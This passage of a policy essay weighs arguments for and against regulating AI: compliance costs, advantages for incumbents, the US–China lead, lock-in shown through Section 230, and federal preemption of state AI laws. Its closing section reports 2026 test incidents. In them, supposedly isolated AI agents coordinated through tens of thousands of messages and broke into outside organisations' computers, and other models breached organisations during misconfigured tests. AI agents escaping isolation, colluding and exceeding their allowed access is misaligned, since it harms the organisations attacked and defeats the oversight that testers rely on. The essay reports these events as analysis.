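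His examples from environmental law have a similar limit. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. He also credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with helping to create the electric car industry. That mandate gave manufacturers a reason to make a particular product. An AI audit requirement would create demand for auditors, but it would help developers innovate only if it led them to build something customers wanted.

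Some of Abiri's evidence is weaker still. IBM reported that new standards for tracking the origin of data had cut the time needed to clear data for use by about 60%, but this is the company's own figure for its own programme. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence about AI rules, but its questions to investors were about digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrencies. His evidence as a whole supports the narrower conclusion that the cost of a rule depends heavily on its design.

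### Rules that favour large companies

Some compliance costs are the same for every company, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a rule requires $200,000 of legal work a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $2 million in revenue, but only 0.002% for one with $10 billion. Over time, small companies may close or never start, which would leave the large ones with fewer rivals and more influence over the next rule.

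The GDPR also provides good evidence of this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Large companies may therefore gain from a rule they never asked for because customers think it safer to deal with them.

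The $500 million revenue threshold in the American frontier laws avoids much of this problem and gives start-ups below it a small advantage over larger rivals. For frontier developers, compliance also costs little compared with computing. Abiri cites an OpenAI estimate that one very large data centre could cost $100 billion. Spending $10 million on audits would add only 0.01% to that.

But the threshold doesn't fully remove the problem. A company approaching $500 million in revenue may face a sudden increase in duties, which could make it more willing to sell itself to a larger rival. Laws on the use of AI, such as Colorado's, also reach far beyond frontier developers. And a legislature could lower the threshold later, perhaps at the request of companies already above it.

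The same threshold can leave a dangerous model exempt, especially if the developer gives the model away and so earns little from it.

Other rules are designed to weaken large companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how the biggest online platforms treat their competitors, and Bradford argues that it could encourage a greater variety of companies to innovate. The objection about incumbents is therefore strongest against rules with high fixed costs and no exemptions, and gives little reason to oppose rules that apply only to the largest companies.

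### Competition with China

Many American officials and executives argue that the United States cannot afford strict AI rules, because China would keep going and take the lead. David Sacks put it this way, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*: the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says that it makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

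1. A country that moves faster for a while can gain a lasting lead.
2. Rules slow development enough to affect who leads.
3. Being first makes a country safer, even after allowing for the dangers of developing AI quickly with few safeguards.

#### The American case at the G20

The US government presented its approach as a model for other countries when it hosted the G20 ministers in North Carolina in September 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, credited American progress to "flexible policy frameworks". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), he said such frameworks would drive economic growth and prosperity.

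According to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*, Kratsios told the delegates that countries supporting the Carolina Principles would avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI and focus on "novel" situations. The principles themselves are less restrictive than this suggests. They cover emerging technologies in general and don't mention AI. They recommend new rules where existing law can't adequately deal with something novel, and many supporters of frontier laws would say that this describes mass-casualty risks from AI. They also let each country apply them flexibly.

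Kratsios said that China had signed too. If rules slow a country down, the United States would benefit from China regulating its own companies, so urging China to regulate lightly makes little sense as a way to win a race. The policy makes more sense as a way to keep foreign markets open, since nearly all of the largest AI companies are American. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute, told The Indian Express that the administration wants the rest of the world to stay "within the American tech ecosystem".

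The administration had not settled on light regulation for the most capable American models either. Axios reported during the meeting that the White House had finished, but not published, a framework for reviewing some of them before release. Officials were also debating whether to create a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers.

#### How long American leads last

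Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last long. On one popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. He explains that AI knowledge spreads quickly because researchers publish their methods and change jobs, developers release model weights, and the cost of matching an earlier model falls fast.

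More recent estimates either compare test scores or measure how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Caixin Global (2026) reports the test-score comparison from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives one by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the lag in months using an index that combines many tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch's figure, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, looks at whether the gap will widen.

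Researchers have also estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. Epoch AI estimated the gap in general ability, and Barry estimated the gap in computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla.

| Comparison | Basis | Gap | Source |
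|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese models | Test performance, 2026 AI Index | 2.7% | Caixin Global |
| US and Chinese models | LiveBench score, autumn 2026 | 3%, down from 9% in May | Mint |
| US and Chinese models | Combined index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| US and Chinese models | Review of existing estimates, December 2026 | 6 to 7 months, plus perhaps 2 for unreleased models | ChinaTalk |
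| US and Chinese models | Outlook in November 2026 | May reach 9 months | Ahmed |
| Closed and open-weight models | Combined index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open-weight models | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Closed and open-weight models | Computer security tests | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

A small difference in scores can still represent months of work. On LiveBench, the best Chinese model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. When the best models approach the highest possible score on a test, their scores end up close together even if one model is clearly more capable on harder problems. The figures in months are therefore a better check on Abiri's claim.

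They support him in one respect, which is that no single model provides a lasting advantage, since a rival can usually match a given American model in well under a year. But the American lead has lasted. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, because American companies have kept releasing better models before Chinese ones caught up. Abiri's evidence that the gap had almost closed by early 2025 was misleading.

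The open-weight estimates also need care. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The estimate also compares models running on large commercial systems. On another index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading closed model. Most people who download the most capable open models can't run them on their own equipment, though a government or a well-funded criminal group might be able to.

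#### Would a slower America lose its lead?

Sacks's argument implies that each month America slows down brings China a month closer. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, argues that a slowdown would narrow the gap by less than that because Chinese developers depend on American progress. They can train a model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), copy methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data after its price has fallen.

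The article relies on estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation seems to help the Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months. The remaining lead is close to the one that Epoch and others observe.

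A 16-fold increase in computing power takes four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of lead, each adds a little over three months. American developers could then give up half of their computing power and lose roughly half of their present lead. If they kept building at full speed but delayed each public release by six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for new models to copy. The true gap might stay the same or even grow.

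ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce, and the importance of distillation may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China may fall further behind, but an American slowdown would then slow China less. American developers could still lose their lead if they stopped for long enough.

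How much a rule would reduce the lead over China also depends on what it requires. A halt to frontier development would clearly use up some of the lead, but a company that has to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents can still train its next model while it complies. Someone who opposes both rules because of China has to show that publishing and reporting would cause a significant delay.

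Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America needed to be, none had a clear answer. Qian also thinks they exaggerate several of China's strengths. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the power to train better models without more advanced chips.

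#### China's own rules

China does regulate AI. Besides security assessments, its 2023 rules require companies to register their algorithms and make their services respect "core socialist values". Abiri cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the rules "quite heavy-handed". By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered.

This disproves the claim that Chinese developers work without restrictions, but it doesn't show that China would accept limits on frontier development. China's rules mostly cover the content that services provide to the public, and before adopting them the government dropped a proposal to require a licence for every service. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China regulates leniently to give its companies a short-term advantage. Abiri agrees that fear of falling behind has weakened rules in both countries.

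#### Shared dangers

Abiri's main objection is that winning the race might not make the winner safer. A model that helps criminals write malicious software or design a biological weapon endangers every country, including the one that built it. If competitors copy each advance within months, faster American progress also means that hostile groups get the same ability sooner. He also fears that, in the longer term, countries will race to deploy systems that nobody can control.

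A short lead can still be useful for defence. Barry estimates that open-weight models reach a given level of skill at computer security six or seven months after closed ones. During that time, companies could use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before most attackers can exploit them. Abiri accepts that giving up some oversight might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits, but doubts that it would.

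His evidence about past leads may also be a poor guide to the future. ChinaTalk notes that a model able to write software by itself could help build its successor. If that made the leading company improve faster than its followers could copy it, a six-month lead might grow. This is the best reply to Abiri's first point, but it makes his third more serious, because the company would be developing its most dangerous systems with very little time to test them.

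American law can't stop a foreign company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, so Abiri's argument is strongest as a case for international agreements. The fear of losing a race makes those agreements harder to reach.

### If every rule could be repealed at once

Even if a legislature could repeal any rule at any time, the argument from lost benefits would still apply to what people had already lost. Easy repeal would limit further losses only if legislators noticed them, and the people harmed by delay are hard to identify.

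Compliance costs would also last as long as each rule was in force, and companies wouldn't recover what they had spent. Rules that could end suddenly might even raise costs, because companies would have to prepare for duties that never applied, as some did in Colorado. These two arguments therefore belong in the ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, and don't by themselves justify demanding stronger evidence for a rule than for leaving a technology alone.

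The argument about incumbents would lose the most force if any new majority could remove a rule immediately. Large companies gain most from a burdensome rule when they can keep it in place for years, which would then be harder. A start-up that had closed in the meantime wouldn't reopen, but new ones could take its place.

Whether the argument about China holds depends on how easily a country can catch up. Repealing a rule would let American developers speed up again, but it wouldn't recover the months they had lost. If followers catch up as easily as Abiri thinks, America could too, provided that Chinese companies kept publishing models it could learn from. If a lead grows once a country has it, even a brief rule could do permanent damage. Fear of falling behind China could also keep a temporary decision not to regulate in place indefinitely, since nobody has said how large America's lead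 must be before regulation can begin.

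## Whether a decision not to regulate can be undone

A government that does not regulate AI this year keeps the legal power to do so next year, but critics of loosening argue that it may by then be unable to use that power. The worked example on waiting treated this risk as a single number, *a*. The risk can grow if people come to depend on the absence of a rule, the industry gains political power, officials never learn enough to regulate well, or the technology spreads too far to recall.

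### When people depend on having no rule

Customers, like companies, plan around the absence of a rule. Suppose no rule limits what an AI tutor may record about children. A company gives the tutor to schools free because it earns money from the data, and the schools stop paying for human tutors. A privacy rule five years later would end that income and might leave the schools with no tutors at all, so the schools could oppose a rule they would have welcomed at the start.

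Dickinson and Frazier describe the same process protecting regulation, as audit firms defend the statute that gave them their business. Whichever arrangement comes first gains defenders, so dependence alone doesn't favour either side. Dependence isn't always a sign of a mistake either, since people mostly come to depend on things they find useful. But it means a rule may cost more to introduce the longer a legislature waits. The worked example left this out by keeping the cost of a rule at 20 in every period.

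### When the industry gains political power

Callander (2025) describes regulation as a race between officials who are learning about a technology and an industry that is gaining the power to stop them. He sets out this model in words, without equations or estimates, in *Regulating AI*, a chapter of the National Bureau of Economic Research volume *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and colleagues 2025).

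When a technology is new, the government could easily impose a rule but doesn't know which rule is right. Like Gans, Callander assumes that people learn about a technology mainly by using it, so knowledge grows as the industry grows. But the industry's political power grows too, and by the time officials know what to do, the industry may be strong enough to block them. Gans took as given whether people could stop using AI after bad news. Callander makes this depend on politics, so a government may lose the ability to withdraw a technology that it could withdraw today.

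Suppose officials need to watch 50 million people use a product before they know how to regulate it, but its makers can block any rule once they have 30 million users. Officials who wait until they know how to regulate the product will then always be too late. Halving the industry's growth rate would give them more time but wouldn't help, because the product would still reach 30 million users first. Officials would have to learn from fewer users, perhaps through trials, or make it harder for a large industry to turn its size into political power.

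Callander proposes ways to keep a growing AI industry from blocking later regulation. An industry's power depends on how many voters work in it or for its suppliers, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has, and where its voters live. Large profits provide only some of these. A legislature could therefore keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the most popular message, for instance by treating model developers differently from the businesses that build apps on their models. It could also give authority over AI to an independent agency while the industry is still weak. The industry would later have to win over a large majority of legislators to take that authority away. Callander accepts that the industry might capture the agency instead, but thinks a new agency devoted to AI would make this less likely.

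He adds that the first companies can use their influence against competitors as well as officials. They lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods, so later companies copy those methods to avoid being shut out, and nobody tries the alternatives. This should worry supporters of regulation too, because the companies in his account use official standards to shut out their rivals.

The American AI industry's recent record only partly fits his account. The industry has a great deal of money, and MacCleery writes in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026) that more than 150 lobbyists apparently worked to weaken Colorado's AI Act. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry has also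 repeatedly failed to get Congress to override state laws. It may lack public sympathy. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters in November 2026 said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

Callander's argument is about blocking bills, and the industry was trying to pass them, so these defeats don't refute it. Blocking is much easier. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one. Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law, although disagreement among legislators could explain that without any lobbying.

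### When officials never learn to regulate

Governments usually build expertise because a law gives them work to do. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Without such duties, an agency receives no reports from companies and has little reason to hire people who can read them. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, complained in February 2026 that the government was "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI" and wanted Congress to create a new agency (Broadband Breakfast, *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists*, 2026).

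But a government can learn about AI without regulating it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought in 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute had greater technical capacity than the US center. A legislature that wants to delay rules can avoid most of this problem by paying for researchers in the meantime.

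Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, worry about a lack of laws as well as a lack of experts. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that let them release software sooner but make each later change harder. By analogy, "regulatory debt" builds up when a government relies on laws written for other industries and purposes instead of passing laws suited to a new technology.

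Their main example is privacy. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended banning secret databases and letting people see and correct their own records. Congress wrote these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. It later passed separate laws for particular kinds of data, such as health data, bank records and video rentals. The video rental law came after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. When companies began collecting data on the internet in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission had to rely on its general power to punish unfair or deceptive conduct. AI companies now train their models on data from markets that Congress never fully regulated.

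Ramzanali and Lenhart use the same idea to criticise a popular proposal for AI, an industry-run regulator modelled on the stockbrokers' regulator FINRA. A government agency supervises FINRA, which enforces federal laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century. An AI version would have no such laws to enforce and might have no government supervisor.

The privacy example shows that a gap in the law can last for half a century, but not that each year made the gap harder to close, which the comparison with debt implies. The comparison also gives little support to the quickest remedies. Ramzanali and Lenhart think rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary, but count such rules among the patches that add to the debt. They would rather Congress set up an expert agency with power over data, competition and safety testing.

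### When the technology spreads too far

A determined government could buy out the companies that depend on an old rule, overrule a powerful industry or hire experts, but it couldn't recall a model's published weights. Published weights are therefore the only one of the four problems that a legislature can't limit by promising to reconsider soon. Even if a ban on state rules ended on time, every model that developers had published in the meantime would stay in circulation.

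### The example of Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for an allegedly defamatory message posted by a user. The court treated Prodigy as the publisher because it controlled its message boards, screening posts with software and having "Board Leaders" remove those that broke its guidelines, as the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* explains. The ruling penalized the company for trying to moderate posts, and Congress passed Section 230 early the next year to undo it.

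Section 230 protects websites that remove material in good faith. Under another part of the law, a website does not count as the publisher or speaker of what other people post, so in most cases nobody can sue it over those posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court read this second protection broadly. Distributors such as bookshops could traditionally be liable if they knew they were selling defamatory material, but the court held that a website was immune even after someone had told it about a harmful post. Later rulings extended the immunity to recommendation algorithms and some product design decisions.

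Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that the effects of Section 230 had proved "nearly uncorrectable once the industry matured". Carson explains in *Learning From Section 230* that when the law passed, only 16% of Americans had internet access and Facebook was eight years away. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law", one that settles who will govern an industry but not how. In his view, it caused stagnation both in the courts, which dismissed the cases from which they might have developed rules for websites, and in Congress, which could rarely assemble the votes to change the statute.

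Congress amended Section 230 in 2018 so that it no longer blocks claims under certain sex trafficking laws, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). Broader changes have stalled. In July 2021 a White House spokeswoman said the Biden administration was reviewing the law, according to Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*. In December 2025 five Republican and five Democratic senators sponsored the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal Section 230 after two years. In 2026 the bill was still waiting for a committee to consider it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

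The courts have done more. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* reports that a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that TikTok could be liable for what its algorithm recommended. Another court has since ruled the other way in a case about Facebook, calling the law's reach "a question for Congress". In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for breaking consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026). Meta later reached a $17 billion settlement with many states (Aaro, 2026, *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*). Carson is therefore right about Congress but too pessimistic about the law as a whole, because companies now face serious legal risk, even though it took almost thirty years.

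#### Did it last because it works?

Defenders of Section 230 say it has lasted because the internet needs it. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks its greatest benefit is that judges can dismiss weak cases before they become expensive. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, Masnick (2026) criticises an August 2026 decision that treats the law as a defence against liability rather than as protection from being sued. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that a website can no longer appeal immediately after losing an early argument about Section 230, and may have to fight the whole case first.

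Large companies can afford this better than small ones. Doctorow (2026) argues in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever* that small, well-run online communities are especially vulnerable to legal threats. Brannon and Holmes (2024) write in *Section 230* that if Congress repealed Section 230, the constitutional right to free speech would still protect websites from some claims, but probably from fewer. Other experts warned The Washington Times (2026) that websites might respond by removing too much content or by stopping moderation.

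The test for lock-in is whether legislators would change the law if doing so were easy. Many clearly would, but they don't necessarily agree on what should replace it. Senator Dick Durbin, a sponsor of the repeal bill, said a deadline would "force Big Tech to come to the table", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. That suggests he would accept a revised law. Section 230 has probably survived both because it has real benefits and because a better version is hard to agree on.

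#### What kind of decision was it?

Section 230 is a statute, though people often cite it as an example of leaving an industry alone. If Congress had done nothing in 1996, courts would have kept deciding case by case when a website was liable. Carson describes some critics who think this would have produced better law. Dickinson and Frazier make much the same argument about AI, and they could reasonably cite Section 230 as a mistaken early statute that became hard to change.

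The example is therefore poor evidence about simple inaction, which leaves courts and states free to respond. It is better evidence about laws that stop others from responding, as a federal ban on state AI rules would.

### Five attempts to override state AI laws

#### The ten-year ban

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws aimed specifically at AI. Budget bills need only 51 votes in the Senate, so the ban's supporters hoped to pass it without much Democratic help. The Dispatch reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it.

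The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) describes how the plan collapsed. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it. A five-year compromise in the Senate failed to win support, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had backed the ban, decided that Congress should first pass national laws on privacy and children's safety. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, argued that China doesn't regulate AI province by province.

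#### The defence bill

Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, with Trump's support. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, gave up in December 2025, saying the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the failure to proposing preemption without a serious federal standard. It predicts that the industry will have to offer more next time, since AI is becoming less popular.

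#### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order threatened states' broadband money and directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It didn't cancel any state law.

#### The White House framework

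On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would bar states from regulating AI development. It would also bar states from penalising developers when someone else uses their products unlawfully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and their control over where companies build data centres. MacCleery objects that the framework would displace state AI laws "for now and forever" while creating no regulator and few real standards.

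Her criticism of the missing standards is stronger than her claim that the framework would override every state AI law, because the White House listed several powers that states would keep. Republicans also planned to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

#### The bipartisan draft

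The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan was the first of these proposals to offer substantial federal duties in return. Developers that broke its safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself doesn't distinguish this from preemption. Carson called the draft a "generational mistake" because states could no longer go beyond the federal standard on how companies develop models. (The bills that followed the summer's safety incidents changed this part again.)

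### How hard each version would be to undo

| Proposal | How long it would last | Federal duties in place of state rules | How states could regulate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Ten years | None | When the ban ended, or earlier if Congress lifted it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Until a president revoked it | None | They still can, but risk lawsuits and the loss of broadband money |
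| White House framework, March 2026 | No end date | A light national standard without a new regulator | Only if Congress passed another law |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Three years | Safety plans and independent audits for large frontier developers | When the freeze ended, unless Congress renewed it |

The most important difference between a permanent and a temporary ban on state AI rules is which side must pass a new law. Opponents of a permanent ban need the House, usually 60 senators and the president's signature to repeal it. A temporary ban expires unless its supporters can win the same approval to extend it. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, so even after a large election victory they couldn't repeal a permanent ban without some Republican votes, and Trump could still veto the repeal.

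The damage from a ban can also grow faster than its length. Take the worked example's figures again, with harm of 100 a period and a rule costing 20. Let each period be a year, and suppose that the technology is dangerous and that states would learn this and regulate it after the first year. With no federal rule, a three-year ban would then cause an extra loss of 80 in each of two years, or 160 in total. A ten-year ban would cause the same loss in each of nine years, or 720 in total. The longer ban does 4.5 times as much damage but lasts only about 3.3 times as long, because states would not have regulated in the first year anyway. These figures leave out any benefit from preventing bad state laws.

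Even three years may be too long if the technology changes quickly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

A temporary ban may also become permanent. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year ban on state and local taxes on internet access, which it kept renewing and made permanent in 2016. That may reflect the ban's popularity rather than lock-in, since few voters want to pay a tax on internet access. A ban on AI rules might have less support when it came up for renewal. But companies would have had years to build their businesses around it, and on Callander's account they would also have more power to defend it. An end date therefore makes preemption easier to undo but doesn't guarantee that it will end.

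### Preemption with and without a federal rule

When Congress overrides state laws, it usually replaces them with a federal rule, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. They also cite a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates private companies or people in that field. A ban on state AI laws that included no such federal regulation might therefore fail in court.

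In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) disagree that a replacement is necessary. They point to the ban on internet taxes and to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which stopped states from blocking companies that wanted to offer telecommunications services. In both cases, they say, Congress relied on existing law and left the field mostly free. The tax ban is the better example, because the Telecommunications Act required federal regulators to hold back only in certain cases and left them much of their authority over the industry. Frazier and Thierer also mention the 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airlines' prices and routes. Federal officials continued to regulate aircraft safety, which is closer than prices and routes to the risks that frontier AI laws address.

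Carson compares preemption without a federal framework to Section 230, and says it would stop states from applying their ordinary liability law to AI. This overstates the effect of the ten-year ban, which, as Frazier and Thierer explain, exempted laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing comparable work. Someone hurt by a badly designed AI product could still have sued under a state's general rules on defective products, and courts could have developed the law as more cases arrived. Section 230 blocks many such cases. The White House framework is much closer to Section 230, because it would protect developers from state penalties when other people misuse their products.

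Preemption is less dangerous when it comes with a federal rule, because the rule can prevent harm while the states are unable to act. The rule can also help officials keep learning about AI. The June draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the government should know more about frontier models when preemption ends than when it began. Preemption without a federal rule would produce no reports or audits to learn from. State officials who had worked on AI might move to other subjects, and a legislature that regained its power to regulate after ten years could have few people left who knew how to use it.

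But a weak federal rule could last longer than a bare ban on state rules. Legislators could point to the weak rule whenever someone asked for more, while the end of a bare ban would leave an obvious gap. Congress has replaced a strict state rule with a weak national one before. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a far weaker federal standard. Most experts thought the food was safe, so the public may have lost little. Replacing a state rule that prevented real harm would be much more serious.

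### Could Congress simply change its mind?

Defenders of preemption reply that it restricts only the states. Under the ten-year ban, Congress could have passed a national AI law at any time, and federal agencies could have kept making their own rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that Congress has often acted quickly when states went too far, and that it doesn't have to settle the division of power all at once.

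Congress seems to act faster on laws that industry wants. When food companies wanted protection from Vermont's law, Congress provided it within weeks. In the 1960s car manufacturers first opposed national limits on exhaust fumes, then asked for them when several states began considering their own, and Congress acted within a few years. But Congress took 22 years to reduce an industry's protection under Section 230, even by a narrow exception. A few cases can't prove a rule, but these fit Callander's claim that an established industry can block changes it dislikes. They also suggest that state laws are one of the main reasons companies ask for federal ones, and a ban on state laws would remove that reason.

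Public opinion can turn against an industry faster than the industry gains power. Transformer argues that each month of delay has hurt AI companies' chances of winning a federal ban on state AI laws, because voters increasingly distrust the companies. If so, waiting hasn't made the lack of rules in the United States permanent. But states were free to act throughout that time, and their laws kept AI regulation in public debate. This therefore doesn't show how Congress would behave if it had already blocked state laws.

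#### One market, one rule

Another reply is that national rules are normal for products sold across the country. Frazier and Thierer list airlines, trucking, banking and medicines as examples. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, complains that state online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they would need to do so. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about growth.

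Fu and Phillips-Robins accept the general argument but apply it more narrowly. They think a single rule makes the most sense for developing AI models, because a few companies build the models at great expense and sell them everywhere. It makes less sense for uses such as mortgage decisions, where states already have experience. They also warn supporters of innovation that a national regulator can become a bottleneck, which is how critics describe the agencies that regulate medicines and nuclear power.

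This is a good argument for having a national rule, but it doesn't make the rule easier to correct. A mistake in a national rule affects everyone, and officials can't compare its results with those in a state that chose differently. Alan Butler of EPIC, a privacy group, wants Congress to adopt the strongest protections that states have tried, which it could do only if states had been free to try them.

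#### State laws can harden too

Andy Jung warned that state laws also become harder to override as they multiply, and some historical evidence supports him. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress does best to act after state laws have begun to conflict but before they become deeply entrenched. If Congress waits until every harm is clear, it may act too late.

A mistaken state law is easier to correct than a mistaken federal one. Colorado's legislature replaced its own AI Act within two years. Congress could have overridden the Act if the legislature had kept it, but no other legislature can override Congress. A bad state law also leaves people in other states free to choose something better, unless companies follow it everywhere.

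California is the hardest case for this argument, because companies often follow its rules nationwide and Congress may be reluctant to overrule so large a state. When Congress took over the regulation of exhaust fumes in 1967, it allowed only California to seek permission to keep stricter limits. Car manufacturers then had to meet two standards, which they found easier than meeting a separate one for each state.

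## How the safety incidents of 2026 changed positions

In July 2026 two leading AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Over the next five months many executives and politicians, including a few of President Trump's allies, called for stricter rules. But some of them had changed their minds before July. The companies' warnings, the November election and voters' worries about jobs also pushed people towards regulation.

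### The incidents

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, announced that it had been attacked. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built on its models were responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the attack began during an internal test that prompted models to break into computer systems, and that it involved a model OpenAI had not released.

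In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Another disclosure that month concerned an AI system's access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

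None of these incidents was a catastrophe as the frontier laws define the term. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents the leading companies have disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

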